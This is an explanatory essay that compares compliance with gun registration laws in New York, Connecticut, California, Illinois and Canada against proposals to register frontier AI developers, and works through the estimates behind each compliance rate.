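# What unregistered guns show about registering AI developers

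## What does a registration mandate ask, and why compare gun owners with AI developers?

A registration mandate is a legal duty to tell the state that one holds a listed thing or does a listed activity. Car owners live under one, as do pesticide makers, companies that sell securities and, in some places, people who own guns. Congress barred a general federal gun register in 1986, so American gun registers belong mostly to states and cities, while Canada and New Zealand have set up national ones. Several of these laws reached back to guns that people already had at home, and many owners never came forward. After New York's SAFE Act of 2013, for instance, owners registered only a small fraction of the assault weapons that outside estimates placed in the state. (An assault weapon is a legal category of semi-automatic guns, which each law defines differently, usually by listed features or models.)

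Since 2023 several legal scholars have proposed a register for frontier developers, meaning companies or other bodies that train AI models above a legal threshold. Each law sets its own threshold, usually an amount of computation. New York has now opened a register, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A sceptic can cite gun owners who did not register as a warning that the people a state most wants to find will stay away, while someone drafting an AI register can study what put those owners off.

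### Registration, licensing and bans

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) describes registration as a condition of taking part legally in a jurisdiction, namely that some government agency knows about the person, property or product. She calls what the state gains "legibility", a term she takes from James Scott. Her definition does not require the person to be competent or the product to be safe.

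Licensing requires people to get permission before they possess something or carry out an activity, while registration only records that they do. Two US senators have proposed a federal licence for gun buyers, and The Truth About Guns, a gun-rights site, reports that applicants would first have to complete firearm safety training. For AI, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) describes licences that a government could require for a data centre, for training a model and for releasing it. The conditions might include secure facilities and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. An official could refuse a licence at any of those points, whereas a developer who only had to register could file the information and continue without approval.

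A ban forbids something altogether. Legislatures often soften a gun ban by grandfathering, which means letting people keep newly banned items they already own, often on condition that they register them. Many of the owners who failed to register had just seen their legislature ban new sales of guns like theirs, so their refusal may reflect the ban as much as the registration requirement.

In practice, registration and licensing overlap. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as ways to regulate AI. They note that regulators do not clearly separate registration from licensing, and that some so-called registers work like licences. Hadfield's proposal for registering AI is also close to licensing. It sets no safety standards, but a government could suspend a registration, and commercial buyers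 would then have to stop using the model. She calls this an off-switch. A developer deciding whether to register would be right to consider that power as well as the paperwork.

### What a register is for

A gun register lets the police trace a weapon from a crime scene to its last registered owner. Guha and colleagues describe a similar use for AI registration, which would help a regulator tell which reports of harm concern the same system and which developer to follow up with.

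A register also gives officials somebody to contact. Companies that incorporate must name an agent to accept legal papers on their behalf, which *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites as a basic example of how registration makes a company answerable in court. When the registered things are more hazardous, inspectors use the register to find them. American organisations that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must disclose which ones they keep, who has access and how they secure them. Officials then inspect the sites and run background checks on key people.

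Failing to register is usually also a separate offence. A prosecutor who cannot prove that someone did harm, or meant to, can still prove that they did not register. People who act in the United States for foreign principals, such as governments, risk up to five years in prison if they wilfully fail to register with the Justice Department. Under New York's AI law, a developer can owe $1,000 for each day without a filing, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

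Registration costs money. Somebody has to check that the filings are true, and Guha and colleagues warn that registration takes more staff and expertise than its apparent simplicity suggests.

### Measuring who signed up

The usual measure of success is the compliance rate, which is the number of items (or owners) on the register divided by the number that the law required to be there. The agency can count what is registered, but researchers have to estimate what should have been, using sources such as sales figures and surveys, because nobody keeps a list of unregistered guns. The rate can also differ depending on whether it counts items or owners, since a collector who registers thirty rifles adds thirty to one count and one to the other.

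A compliance rate also averages over people whom the state regards very differently. A register's reach is the share it records of the people or things it is meant to cover, either overall or within each group. In a made-up example, a law covers 1,000 gun owners, of whom 980 break no other law and 20 keep their guns for crime. Of the 980, 30 percent register, or 294 people. The compliance rate is then 31.4 percent if all 20 criminals also register and 29.4 percent if none do. Estimates of the number of owners are rarely accurate enough to distinguish these two cases, even though the register records every criminal in the first and none in the second.

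Timing also matters, because the stock (what people already hold when a law begins) is harder to register than the flow (what they acquire afterwards). The owner of an old rifle has to hear about the law, take a step that brings no obvious benefit, and trust the state with the record. A buyer in a shop wants the gun, and the seller can withhold it until the buyer has filled in the form. Registration is transaction-linked when the law requires it at an event the owner needs, such as a purchase or a licence renewal. The disappointing gun figures come largely from the stock of assault weapons and long guns (rifles and shotguns).

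### The proposal to register AI developers

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) was published when governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about their advanced models. It proposes that developers confidentially tell a national registry how large a model is, how they trained it and on what data, and what they know it can do. The developer would keep the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model above a set threshold would be unlawful.

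They suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. McKernon and colleagues likewise want the threshold just above the models already in use, partly so that developers don't have to file retroactively. Both plans therefore target new models and exempt most existing ones, whereas the gun laws that owners ignored targeted guns people already had.

Supporters start with registration because it requires little of developers. Hadfield's 2026 version requires only disclosure, not any particular test. McKernon and colleagues add that the science of AI safety testing is too immature to support a licence. A government can still ask who is building powerful models even if it cannot yet define a safe one.

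Developers may worry that registration would lead to stricter rules. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licensing, audits and mandatory off-switches among the measures it could later support. Weeks before New York's first registration deadline, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second law with independent audits and possible limits on computing resources. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act in Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Gun owners who refuse to register often say that they, too, expect something worse to follow.

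### The argument from gun owners

Nobody appears to have published the whole comparison, though parts of it are in print. The essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, which dates from when GPT-4 was the state of the art, makes the point that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule and train their models anyway. On the gun side, an opinion piece, Hot Air's *Cory Booker's dangerous gun-control plan* (2019), questions the purpose of a register that can legally "ensnare only the virtuous". Put together, and with registration in place of licensing, the argument runs roughly like this:

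1. When governments ordered gun owners to register, many did not.
2. They stayed away because they feared the scrutiny that registration would bring.
3. AI developers with something to hide fear scrutiny more than ordinary gun owners do.
4. So a register of AI developers will list only the harmless.

The evidence for the opening premise is good as far as the stock of guns goes. The claim about motive is shakier, since owners may also fail to register because they never heard of the requirement or never got round to it. The larger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. The argument assumes that a developer who wants to stay off the register can do so about as easily as a gun owner can, but showing that fear gives both a reason to hide doesn't show that both are able to.

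A developer can register honestly and still release a dangerous model, because nobody, including the developer, can reliably predict what these models will do at scale. Much of Hadfield's case for a register rests on this uncertainty, whereas gun owners generally know what a rifle does.

The opposing view is that gun registers failed for reasons that hardly apply to large companies. A rifle fits in a cupboard, its owner is one of millions, and he may never need anything from the state after buying it. A frontier developer has offices, investors, suppliers of computing power and employees who might talk to a regulator. The comparison looks weaker still if the law registers companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models. People can copy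 a model and hide it somewhat as they can hide a gun, but a large developer seems more like a gun factory. New York's duty falls on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and companies of that size are hard to overlook.

Large developers also have customers who could help enforce registration. Hadfield would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, much as employers check a recruit's right to work, and would penalise buyers who don't. An unregistered developer would then lose sales even if officials never pursued it. McKernon and colleagues expect this to work best between businesses, and see little sense in prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot.

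I would not push the contrast too far, one might say, since companies have their own ways of slipping a duty.

Even without hiding from the state, a well-known company can file late, file badly or build to just under the threshold. Guha and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which almost 55 percent of the sample broke federal reporting rules. Late reports can draw penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had been reluctant to impose them. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit.

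The market check also doesn't affect developers who sell nothing. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) and runs it for its own purposes.

### Reluctant and concealed actors

Much of the disagreement comes from treating everyone missing from a register alike. Some are reluctant actors, who break no law except by failing to register. Others are concealed actors, who avoid the register because being found would let the authorities punish or prevent their other conduct.

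The owner who has kept a rifle for thirty years and distrusts government lists is a reluctant actor. His distrust has some basis in history. According to the NRA (2021), the American gun-rights organisation, New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic firearms in 1991, when it already had the list. A man whose criminal record bars him from owning a gun, but who keeps one anyway, is a concealed actor, and registering it would amount to a confession. The Hot Air piece mentions both kinds of owner. It describes the resistance in Connecticut, New York and California as coming from "the law-abiding", then turns to felons and *Haynes v. United States*, a 1968 Supreme Court ruling that let them invoke the right against self-incrimination. Congress later rewrote the statute at issue in that case.

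AI developers divide along similar lines. A company would be reluctant to register if it worried about leaked trade secrets, expected a licence requirement to follow, or objected on principle. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, an issue of a gun-rights newsletter, urges AI companies to sue the government to keep control of their models, and complains that Anthropic and OpenAI have gone along with the government instead. That complaint, if fair, suggests that the biggest developers are less defiant than many gun owners.

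A developer would be a concealed actor if it evaded export controls, trained a model to help make a biological weapon, or found a dangerous capability in its own tests and expected the state to block the release. The last kind of developer might well register but leave the test out of its filing. It would then count towards the compliance rate, even though the state had not learned what it most needed to know.

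The gun figures mostly measure reluctant actors, because most owners covered by these registers break no other law. The figures are therefore weak evidence about developers with something to hide, whichever side cites them. They are relevant to a claim by Hadfield and colleagues, who concede that most if not all compliance will come from people who mean no harm, but count this as a benefit because anyone who stays off the register may deserve a closer look.

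How much that helps depends on how many of the reluctant actors register. If none of the 20 criminals among the 1,000 owners registers and 30 percent of the others do, 706 people are missing from the list, and fewer than 3 percent of them are criminals. If 95 percent of the others register, only 69 people are missing, and 20 of them, or 29 percent, are criminals. Even then the police need some other record of who should have registered, such as dealers' sales books or, for AI, the accounts of the firms that supply chips and computing power.

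## How many owners registered under New York's SAFE Act and similar state laws?

By June 2015, 23,847 New Yorkers had registered assault weapons under the SAFE Act of 2013, according to the State Police. Nobody has counted the owners who were required to register, so the published compliance rates, mostly between 4 and 10 percent, rely on guesses at that number. Connecticut, California and Illinois also lack a count of the owners their laws required to register.

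### From the SAFE Act to the first count

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Governor Andrew Cuomo's bill, the SAFE Act, reached New York's legislature on the night of January 14, 2013, and he signed it the next day, according to *Assault Rifles and The Impact of New York State’s SAFE Act* (2018), a CityLand article by James Jacobs, a law professor at New York University.

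Before the SAFE Act, a New York law from 2000 treated a semi-automatic gun as a banned assault weapon if it took a detachable magazine and had two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock, a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. The SAFE Act lowered the number to one, so the ban now covered legally bought rifles with a single listed feature.

The older law had let people keep any gun made before 1994. The SAFE Act instead exempted existing owners who registered with the State Police by April 15, 2014. They could keep their guns for life but could not sell, give or leave them to anyone else in the state. The stock of legal guns would therefore shrink as their owners died.

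After the deadline, the state did not release the totals. Bill Robinson, a radio host in Rochester, had requested them under the freedom-of-information law. Officials ignored the request, then refused it, and his lawyer sued in 2014. According to the Hudson Valley journalist Smith in *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2019), the court ruled that the SAFE Act kept individual forms secret but did not stop the state from releasing totals. The State Police released them in June 2015.

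The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, reported that owners had registered 44,485 weapons, or about 1.9 each. Tom King, president of the New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, told reporters he was amused by the low numbers and guessed that most of the people on the list were law enforcement officials. If he was right, fewer than 12,000 owners outside law enforcement had registered. But he offered no evidence, and he was campaigning against the law.

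The state does not seem to have published a later total. *The Toughest Gun Control Law In The Nation* (Spitzer, 2020), a review of Jacobs and Zoe Fuhr's book about the act, still used the 2015 count.

### The million behind the 4 percent

The best-known compliance rate for New York is 4 percent. Smith divides 44,000 registered guns by the roughly 1 million guns that meet the law's definition, and attributes the estimate of 1 million to the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the firearms industry's trade association. Using the exact number of registered guns, the rate is 4.4 percent.

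It isn't clear whether the association's million counts guns or owners. Smith gives it as a number of firearms, but The Trace reports that the association estimated that as many as a million New Yorkers own such weapons. If the million means people, the rate should be calculated from the 23,847 registered owners, and it drops to 2.4 percent. A million owners with 1.9 guns each would also have nearly 2 million guns. Neither article explains how the association reached its figure.

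Jacobs gave two conflicting estimates. In CityLand he wrote that "perhaps 10 percent" of owners had registered. That implies about 238,000 owners in total, and about 445,000 weapons if the rest had as many guns each as those who registered. His 2019 book with Fuhr puts the number of assault weapons in New York at 750,000 to 1 million, which implies that 4.4 to 5.9 percent were registered. NYU Law's *Missing the Target*, an article about the book, describes those who registered as "only a tiny fraction" of owners.

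Spitzer, a political scientist at the State University of New York at Cortland, objects that the book cites no source for its range, and he thinks the top of that range is implausible. Several estimates put the number of assault weapons nationwide at about 4 million in 2012, and another put it at about 5 million in 2016. A million guns in New York would be a fifth or a quarter of the national total, in a state with one of the lowest rates of gun ownership.

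Spitzer does not offer a replacement, but his national figures allow a rough one. About 6 percent of Americans live in New York. If they owned assault weapons at the average rate, the state would have had 240,000 to 300,000 of them, and 15 to 19 percent would have been registered. The true registration rate could be higher, since New Yorkers own fewer guns than most Americans. It could also be lower, because the one-feature test covers some pistols and shotguns, which a national estimate might leave out, and because the national estimates themselves may be too low, as Connecticut's register suggests.

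### Unregistered guns that broke no law

Dividing the number of registered guns by the number that met the definition in January 2013 understates compliance, because owners had other lawful ways to deal with a newly banned rifle. They could sell it outside New York before the deadline or alter it so that the ban no longer applied. Retailers sold devices that did this by turning a detachable magazine into a fixed one, and manufacturers introduced models that worked like the banned rifles but lacked the listed features.

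If New York had 300,000 covered guns when Cuomo signed the law, and owners altered or sold 100,000 of them by April 2014, the law would then have required registration of the other 200,000. The 44,485 guns on the register would be 22 percent of those, compared with 15 percent of the original 300,000. Nobody knows how many owners altered or sold their guns. Jacobs saw no basis for concluding that the number of assault weapons in the state had fallen.

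Whether an unregistered gun was lawfully altered or is illegal matters in judging whether owners obeyed, but it matters less to a detective trying to trace a rifle, since neither kind is in the register.

### Connecticut, California and New Jersey

Connecticut passed a similar law in 2013, and owners there registered more than 50,000 assault weapons. The Trace quotes a Hartford Courant columnist who, citing industry analysts, put the number of unregistered weapons at "perhaps as high as 350,000". If 50,000 were registered and 350,000 were not, the compliance rate was 12.5 percent, the lowest his estimate allows.

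Spitzer's objection to the estimate of one million for New York applies here too. Connecticut has about 1 percent of the country's people, but a total of 400,000 would give it about a tenth of the country's assault weapons, based on the 2012 estimate of 4 to 5 million. Dividing that national estimate by population would instead give Connecticut roughly 45,000 to 55,000, about as many as its owners registered. Compliance would then have been close to perfect, which nobody involved believed. Either Connecticut residents own far more than their share of these guns, or the national estimate is too low, at least under definitions as broad as these two states adopted.

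The two states can also be compared without any estimate of the total. New York has more than five times as many people as Connecticut, but its owners registered fewer guns. Connecticut's count per person was about six times as high. If New Yorkers had owned assault weapons at only the rate that Connecticut residents registered them, New York would have had about 270,000, and its compliance rate would have been at most 16 percent. This comparison assumes that ownership rates in the two states were about equal, but it doesn't rely on figures from the gun industry.

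California gave owners a year to register military-style semi-automatic guns. When the period ended in 1990, they had registered about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000, or 2.3 percent. By 2015 the register held 145,253 rifles, pistols and shotguns, and the state supposedly had a million possible assault weapons. The Trace names no source for the 300,000 or the million. Between those dates, California also added guns to its list and required their owners to register them, so the apparent rise from 2 to 15 percent doesn't show that the original holdouts later registered.

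New Jersey has the smallest count, usually given as 947 registrations after its 1990 ban. That count cannot be turned into a rate without a sound estimate of how many owners the ban covered.

### Illinois

Illinois offers a better starting point, because residents who own guns must hold a Firearm Owner's Identification card. More than 2.4 million people have one. When the SAFE Act passed, New York licensed handgun owners, but it required a licence for rifles only in New York City. Even its handgun list, which showed 1.28 million permits in 2011, was a poor guide to the number of living owners, because according to Spitzer the state had not removed anyone who had died since 1936.

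The Protect Illinois Communities Act, signed on January 10, 2023, banned the sale of assault weapons and let existing owners keep theirs if they filed a free online declaration before January 1, 2024. The State Police did not open the website until October. Capitol News Illinois reported an early count of 2,430 people, and the total almost doubled in the final week. By the deadline, 29,357 people had registered 68,992 firearms, according to the Washington Examiner's *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*.

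The 1.2 percent in that headline is the number of registrants divided by the number of card holders:

29,357 ÷ 2,400,000 = 1.2 percent

It is a correct figure for the share of licensed people who registered, but it is not a compliance rate, because most card holders own nothing that the act covers. WBEZ, Chicago's public radio station, cites a national poll from 2022 in which 20 percent of gun owners said they had an AR-15, the best-selling rifle of this type. If the same share holds in Illinois, then 480,000 people should have registered:

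29,357 ÷ 480,000 = 6.1 percent

This second figure could be too low or too high. Some card holders own no gun. If one in five owned none, the expected number of registrants would fall to 384,000 and the rate would rise to 7.6 percent. The poll also asked only about the AR-15, but the act covers other rifles and many shotguns and pistols, so the true number of covered owners could well be larger and the rate lower. Some registrants declared only an accessory that the act also covers, such as a folding stock.

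The law also did not require every owner of a covered gun to register. The Illinois State Police's *Protect Illinois Communities Act, Regulation on Assault Weapons* exempts serving police officers, some retired ones, and guns that residents keep outside the state. Owners could instead transfer a gun to a dealer or to someone in another state before the deadline. According to NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered*, one dealer, Robert Bevis, offered customers replacement bolts that made their rifles manually operated and therefore legal. A few buyers could not register because they bought their rifles in the spring of 2023, when a court order briefly suspended the ban, and so could not truthfully declare that they had owned them before January 10.

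Other estimates of the total vary widely. Dan Eldridge of Federal Firearms Licensees of Illinois, a gun dealers' group, said compliance among actual owners might be between 4 and 8 percent, Lincoln Daily News reported. This implies between 367,000 and 734,000 owners. The poll's 480,000 falls inside that range, which is some reassurance, although the group opposed the ban and had little reason to make compliance look high.

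Roger Krahl, who owns a gun shop in Carpentersville, told NPR Illinois he would be amazed if the state had fewer than 10 million assault weapons. That would be four for every card holder, or about 21 for each of the 480,000 owners estimated from the poll, while the people who registered declared an average of 2.3. WBEZ reports that gun advocates and experts put the number of card holders with banned guns in the "tens of thousands". If there were fewer than 100,000 such owners, at least 29 percent of them registered. But Krahl says his shop alone sold tens of thousands of AR-style guns in the years before the ban, so such a low number for the whole state seems unlikely.

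WBEZ divided the number of registrants in each county by the number of card holders and found the highest rate, 1.8 percent, in McLean County in central Illinois. In rural White County, 23 people registered out of more than 4,300 card holders, or 0.5 percent. If a fifth of card holders in both counties own a covered gun, compliance was about 9 percent in McLean County and under 3 percent in White County. The gap is wider if rural card holders are more likely to own one, as the poll suggests, since 28 percent of AR-15 owners said they lived in rural areas, compared with 17 percent of all adults.

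Cook County, which includes Chicago, banned many of the same guns years before the state did, so fewer of its residents should have had anything to register. Only 0.9 percent of its nearly 731,000 card holders registered anything. Excluding the county raises the Illinois rate from 1.2 to about 1.4 percent of card holders, or from 6 to 7 percent of likely owners.

People kept registering after the deadline. During January 2024, more than 6,000 people declared another 11,802 firearms, bringing the totals to about 35,500 people and 80,794 guns. These totals, the latest WBEZ gives, raise the rate to about 7.4 percent of the 480,000 likely owners. The State Police say the website will stay open indefinitely, though a local prosecutor may treat a late declaration as invalid.

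The registration duty could still end along with the ban. A federal trial judge held that much of the act violated the Second Amendment and blocked all of it, but the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed that decision on July 9, 2026. In the opinion, which Miller (2026) quotes in *Appeals court upholds Illinois assault weapons ban*, the court focuses on AR-15s and thirty-round magazines and leaves the choice to elected representatives.

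By then the Supreme Court had agreed to hear challenges to similar bans in Connecticut and Cook County, which it joined into one case on June 30, according to its *Docket for 25-238* (2025). The justices heard the case on December 2, 2026, and appeared closely divided, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026). The outcome matters to about a dozen states, according to ABC15 Arizona's *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026). Illinois's law is not before the Court, but a broad ruling could effectively strike it down too, the Chicago reporter Seidel explains in *Assault Weapons Ban Case Could Hinge on Two 2nd Amendment Rulings*. Owners who never registered would then no longer have to.

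### What range do the figures support?

The table shows how much each rate depends on the estimated total. These totals don't account for guns that owners altered or moved out of state before the deadline.

| Law and date of count | Registered | Estimated total | Origin of the estimate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | 44,485 guns | 1 million guns | Firearms trade association | 4.4% |
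| New York, 2015 | 44,485 guns | About 445,000 guns | Implied by Jacobs's "perhaps 10 percent" | 10% |
| New York, 2015 | 44,485 guns | 240,000–300,000 guns | National totals from Spitzer, shared out by population | 15–19% |
| Connecticut, after the 2013 law | Over 50,000 guns | Up to 400,000 guns | Industry analysts, through a newspaper columnist | 12.5% or more |
| California, 1990 | About 7,000 guns | 300,000 guns | Unnamed | 2.3% |
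| Illinois, deadline | 29,357 people | 480,000 people | National poll, applied to card holders | 6.1% |
| Illinois, deadline | 29,357 people | 367,000–734,000 people | Gun dealers' group | 4–8% |

It is fairly safe to say that most owners in these three states had not registered when the counts were taken, though the exact rates are harder to establish. If half of New York's assault weapons were registered, the state had only about 89,000 of them. That is about 2 percent of the 2012 national estimate, which is probably too low already, and New York has 6 percent of the country's population. If half of Illinois owners had registered by the deadline, the state had only about 59,000 owners, or one card holder in 40, but the poll suggests one in five. For half to have registered in California, the estimate of 300,000 would have to be about 20 times too high.

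Connecticut is less certain. Half compliance there would require a total of about 100,000 guns, which is quite possible.

New York's registration rate was probably between 4 and 20 percent, so the commonly quoted 4 percent is near the bottom of the range. The top of the range looks high compared with Connecticut's rate, unless many New York owners altered or sold their guns. Connecticut's rate was at least 12 percent and possibly several times that. A reasonable range for Illinois is 4 to 10 percent, and the rate in California's first registration period was perhaps 2 percent.

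## What happened to registration in Canada?

Canadians registered far more of their guns than New Yorkers did. A national long-gun registry, which Parliament created in 1995 and abolished in 2012, recorded about 7 million guns, and a registry that Quebec opened in 2018 now lists about 1.3 million. Both still have a reputation for failure, the national one largely because of its cost and Quebec's because of one early count. In 2026 the federal government offered to pay people who declared guns it had banned, and the results are easy to mistake for a registration rate.

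Canada licenses every gun owner, about 2.3 million people, so officials know whom to contact but not how many rifles and shotguns those people own. Most arguments about compliance stem from that missing number.

### Deadlines, amnesties and a billion dollars

In 1989 a man with a legally bought semi-automatic rifle murdered 14 women at the École Polytechnique, an engineering school in Montreal. The Firearms Act followed in 1995. It required owners to register every gun and to hold a licence, which officials grant after screening the applicant. Canada had registered handguns since the 1930s, so the main change was adding long guns. Canadian law classes most long guns as "non-restricted". Handguns and certain rifles are "restricted", and a third class of guns is "prohibited".

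Registration opened in December 1998. Owners had until January 1, 2001 to get a licence and until the end of 2002 to register their guns. Shortly before the second deadline, the government gave six more months to owners who had told it they meant to register. In 2006 a new Conservative government, which had promised to scrap the registry, announced an amnesty for people with unregistered long guns. It kept renewing the amnesty until Parliament ended long-gun registration in April 2012. So for about six of the nine years after the deadline, people who hadn't registered their long guns ran little risk of prosecution. Restricted and prohibited guns stayed on the register after 2012.

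Much of the registry's bad reputation comes from its cost. In 1995 the Justice Department told Parliament that the programme would cost $119 million (all amounts are in Canadian dollars) and bring in $117 million in fees, for a net cost of $2 million. By March 2005 it had cost $1,044.7 million and brought in $98.7 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canadian Firearms Program* (2006). The net cost was $946 million, or 473 times the forecast, though that multiple is a little misleading because the forecast was a small difference between two large numbers. Spending was nearly nine times what the department had predicted, while fees reached 84 percent of the predicted amount.

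The $946 million also paid for licensing, so registration alone cost less. In 2004 the government capped spending on registration at $25 million a year and stopped charging owners to register. By 2006 the whole programme was receiving $82.3 million a year.

Some of the overspending came from mismanagement. Work on a replacement computer system began before the government had settled the legislation and regulations the system would have to follow. The auditors expected the new system to cost at least $90 million and traced about a third of that to delays. They had tried to audit the programme's costs in 2002 but gave up because the financial data were too unreliable.

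### Seven million records, many of them wrong

To encourage registration and reduce the workload before the deadline, the government accepted incomplete forms. Owners described their own guns, nobody inspected them, and the form did not require the model or the exact barrel length. The Canada Firearms Centre, which ran the registry, planned to correct each record when the gun changed hands. It relied on volunteers, such as dealers and gun-club members, to check the guns, but it was not in contact with them from early 2002 until the summer of 2003. By October 2004 it had verified 27 percent of the guns on the register.

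The Auditor General of Canada then looked at almost 142,000 guns that changed hands after that date and were being checked for the first time. The make was wrong for 12 percent of them, and the action for 9 percent (a bolt-action rifle might turn out to be semi-automatic). Only 0.1 percent were in the wrong legal class. The serial number was wrong for 3 percent, which is probably the most serious of these errors for a detective, who may search for a recovered rifle's number and find nothing. If the other unverified guns had the same error rate, about 150,000 of the 7 million records had a wrong serial number.

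Addresses were poor too. The post office could not deliver 23 percent of the notices telling people that the centre had revoked a registration.

The centre was also slow. In 2003–04 it took more than its promised 30 days to process 45 percent of properly completed registration applications, although it told Parliament it had met the standard. The next year it reported an on-time rate of 89 percent, but the auditors calculated 73 percent. An owner could post his form before the deadline and still not be on the register when the deadline arrived.

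Handguns caused a different problem. About 1.2 million restricted and prohibited guns were already on an older register when the Firearms Act passed, and owners had to register them again by January 1, 2003. By 2006 they had re-registered only about half. The other 600,000 had all been registered once, by their current owners or earlier ones, so outright hostility to registration is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. A 1994 study for the Justice Department had found that many of the old records were outdated or incorrect. Some owners had presumably died, moved or sold their guns. The state still had the information, since police could search the old system, but it had to run two databases.

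### How many guns were there to register?

Canada's compliance rate, like New York's, depends on an estimate of the total number of guns. A survey for the Justice Department in 2000 put that number at just under 8 million. Other estimates, including some that gun groups favoured, were about twice as high.

Vic Toews, the Conservative public safety minister in the registry's last years, accused the previous government of lowering its estimate of the number of long guns in Canada to make compliance look better. In a parliamentary transcript on openparliament.ca, he gives the example of a country with 14 million long guns, of which owners have registered one million. Compliance is low, but officials can raise the reported rate by lowering the 14 million figure, without registering another gun.

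Using the registry's eventual count, the effect looks like this:

7 million ÷ 14 million = 50 percent

7 million ÷ 8 million = 88 percent

Toews was right about the arithmetic and that the choice of total matters. His claim about motive is harder to accept. An official estimate can fall because of a better survey, and Toews admitted that he didn't know what number the old government had ended up with. He was also arguing for abolition. In the same answer he said that licensing was a better screen than registration, while conceding that criminals don't get licences either.

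In 2003–04 the agency told Parliament that almost 90 percent of gun owners had complied with the licensing rules, but its report the following year gave no estimate of compliance. When the Auditor General of Canada asked why, the agency said the underlying information was becoming outdated. The auditors replied that it should either give Parliament a figure or explain why one was hard to produce.

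Even if the larger total is right, compliance in Canada was well above New York's. It would have been as low as 20 percent, the top of the plausible range for the SAFE Act, only if Canada had 35 million guns, or about one for every resident. Even a sceptic of the registry might doubt that there were that many, and the 14 million in Toews's example is well under half that number.

Canada's registry also covered ordinary hunting guns that owners could keep using and selling, whereas New York registered guns it had just banned.

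### Quebec starts again

Quebec opposed the abolition and went to court to keep its share of the federal records. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the federal government could destroy them, so the province had to build a registry without them. Quebec's law took effect on January 29, 2018. It covers only non-restricted guns and gave existing owners a year to register them.

In December 2018, weeks before the deadline, the registry listed 284,125 of an estimated 1.6 million guns, or 18 percent. More owners were voluntarily surrendering guns to the police, and the provincial government softened some of the rules. Owners no longer had to register a gun once they surrendered it, just as New Yorkers didn't have to register rifles they had altered or sold out of state.

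The December figure is still easy to find cited as evidence of mass refusal. The later counts of guns registered to individuals come from a reply by Quebec's public security ministry to an access-to-information request (Ministère de la Sécurité publique, 2026). The percentages below give each count as a share of the same 1.6 million.

| Date | Guns on the register | Share of 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|
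| December 2018 | 284,125 | 18% |
| March 31, 2019 | 392,699 | 25% |
| March 31, 2020 | 1,043,273 | 65% |
| March 31, 2021 | 1,175,786 | 73% |
| March 31, 2022 | 1,214,594 | 76% |
| March 31, 2023 | 1,236,913 | 77% |
| March 31, 2024 | 1,255,994 | 78% |
| March 31, 2025 | 1,276,090 | 80% |
| February 6, 2026 (provisional) | 1,292,230 | 81% |

The register is now about four and a half times as large as it was in December 2018. Half of today's total was added between March 2019 and March 2020, after the deadline. The ministry does not explain the increase. Owners may have registered late, or clerks may have been slow to enter forms that owners had sent on time. Either way, the December count was a poor guide to how many people would refuse to register.

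Since 2022 the register has had a net gain of only about 20,000 guns a year. New purchases could account for all of that gain, so probably few of the remaining holdouts are now registering their guns.

An earlier reply from the Ministère de la Sécurité publique (2024) gives a larger figure of 1,624,482 guns recorded between the registry's launch and February 29, 2024. Although this exceeds 1.6 million, it doesn't show that registration was a complete success, because it is a running total that includes guns that have since left the register and guns that belong to businesses. Individuals had about 1.26 million guns on the register a month later. The ministry's own target was 1.3 million guns by March 2021. It met that target in October 2020 by the running total, but the number registered to individuals was still slightly below 1.3 million in February 2026.

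The 1.6 million is the number of Quebec long guns on the old federal register as of February 2015. It leaves out any gun whose owner had ignored the federal law and any gun bought since. If the federal register had covered 80 percent of Quebec's long guns, for instance, the province had 2 million of them, and today's rate would be about 65 percent instead of 81. The ministry says that the total is difficult to estimate and that this was one reason for creating the registry.

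### Paying owners to come forward

In May 2020 the federal government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15. It added 324 models in December 2024 and 179 in March 2025, and with newly identified variants the list now exceeds 2,500. Owners had to hand these guns in, export them or have them permanently deactivated, and an amnesty protected them from prosecution in the meantime. Unlike owners in New York, they could not keep the guns by registering them.

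The government offered compensation to individuals who declared their guns between January 19 and March 31, 2026. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reports that 37,869 owners declared more than 67,000 guns, or about 1.8 each, close to New York's 1.9. That was about half the number the government had budgeted for. CFJC Today's *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short* (2026) reports that officials had set aside almost $250 million for about 136,000 guns.

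That half is not a compliance rate, because owners did not have to declare their guns to obey the ban. Those who did not want the money could give their guns to the police or deactivate them at their own expense, and they still had time to do so because the amnesty had not ended.

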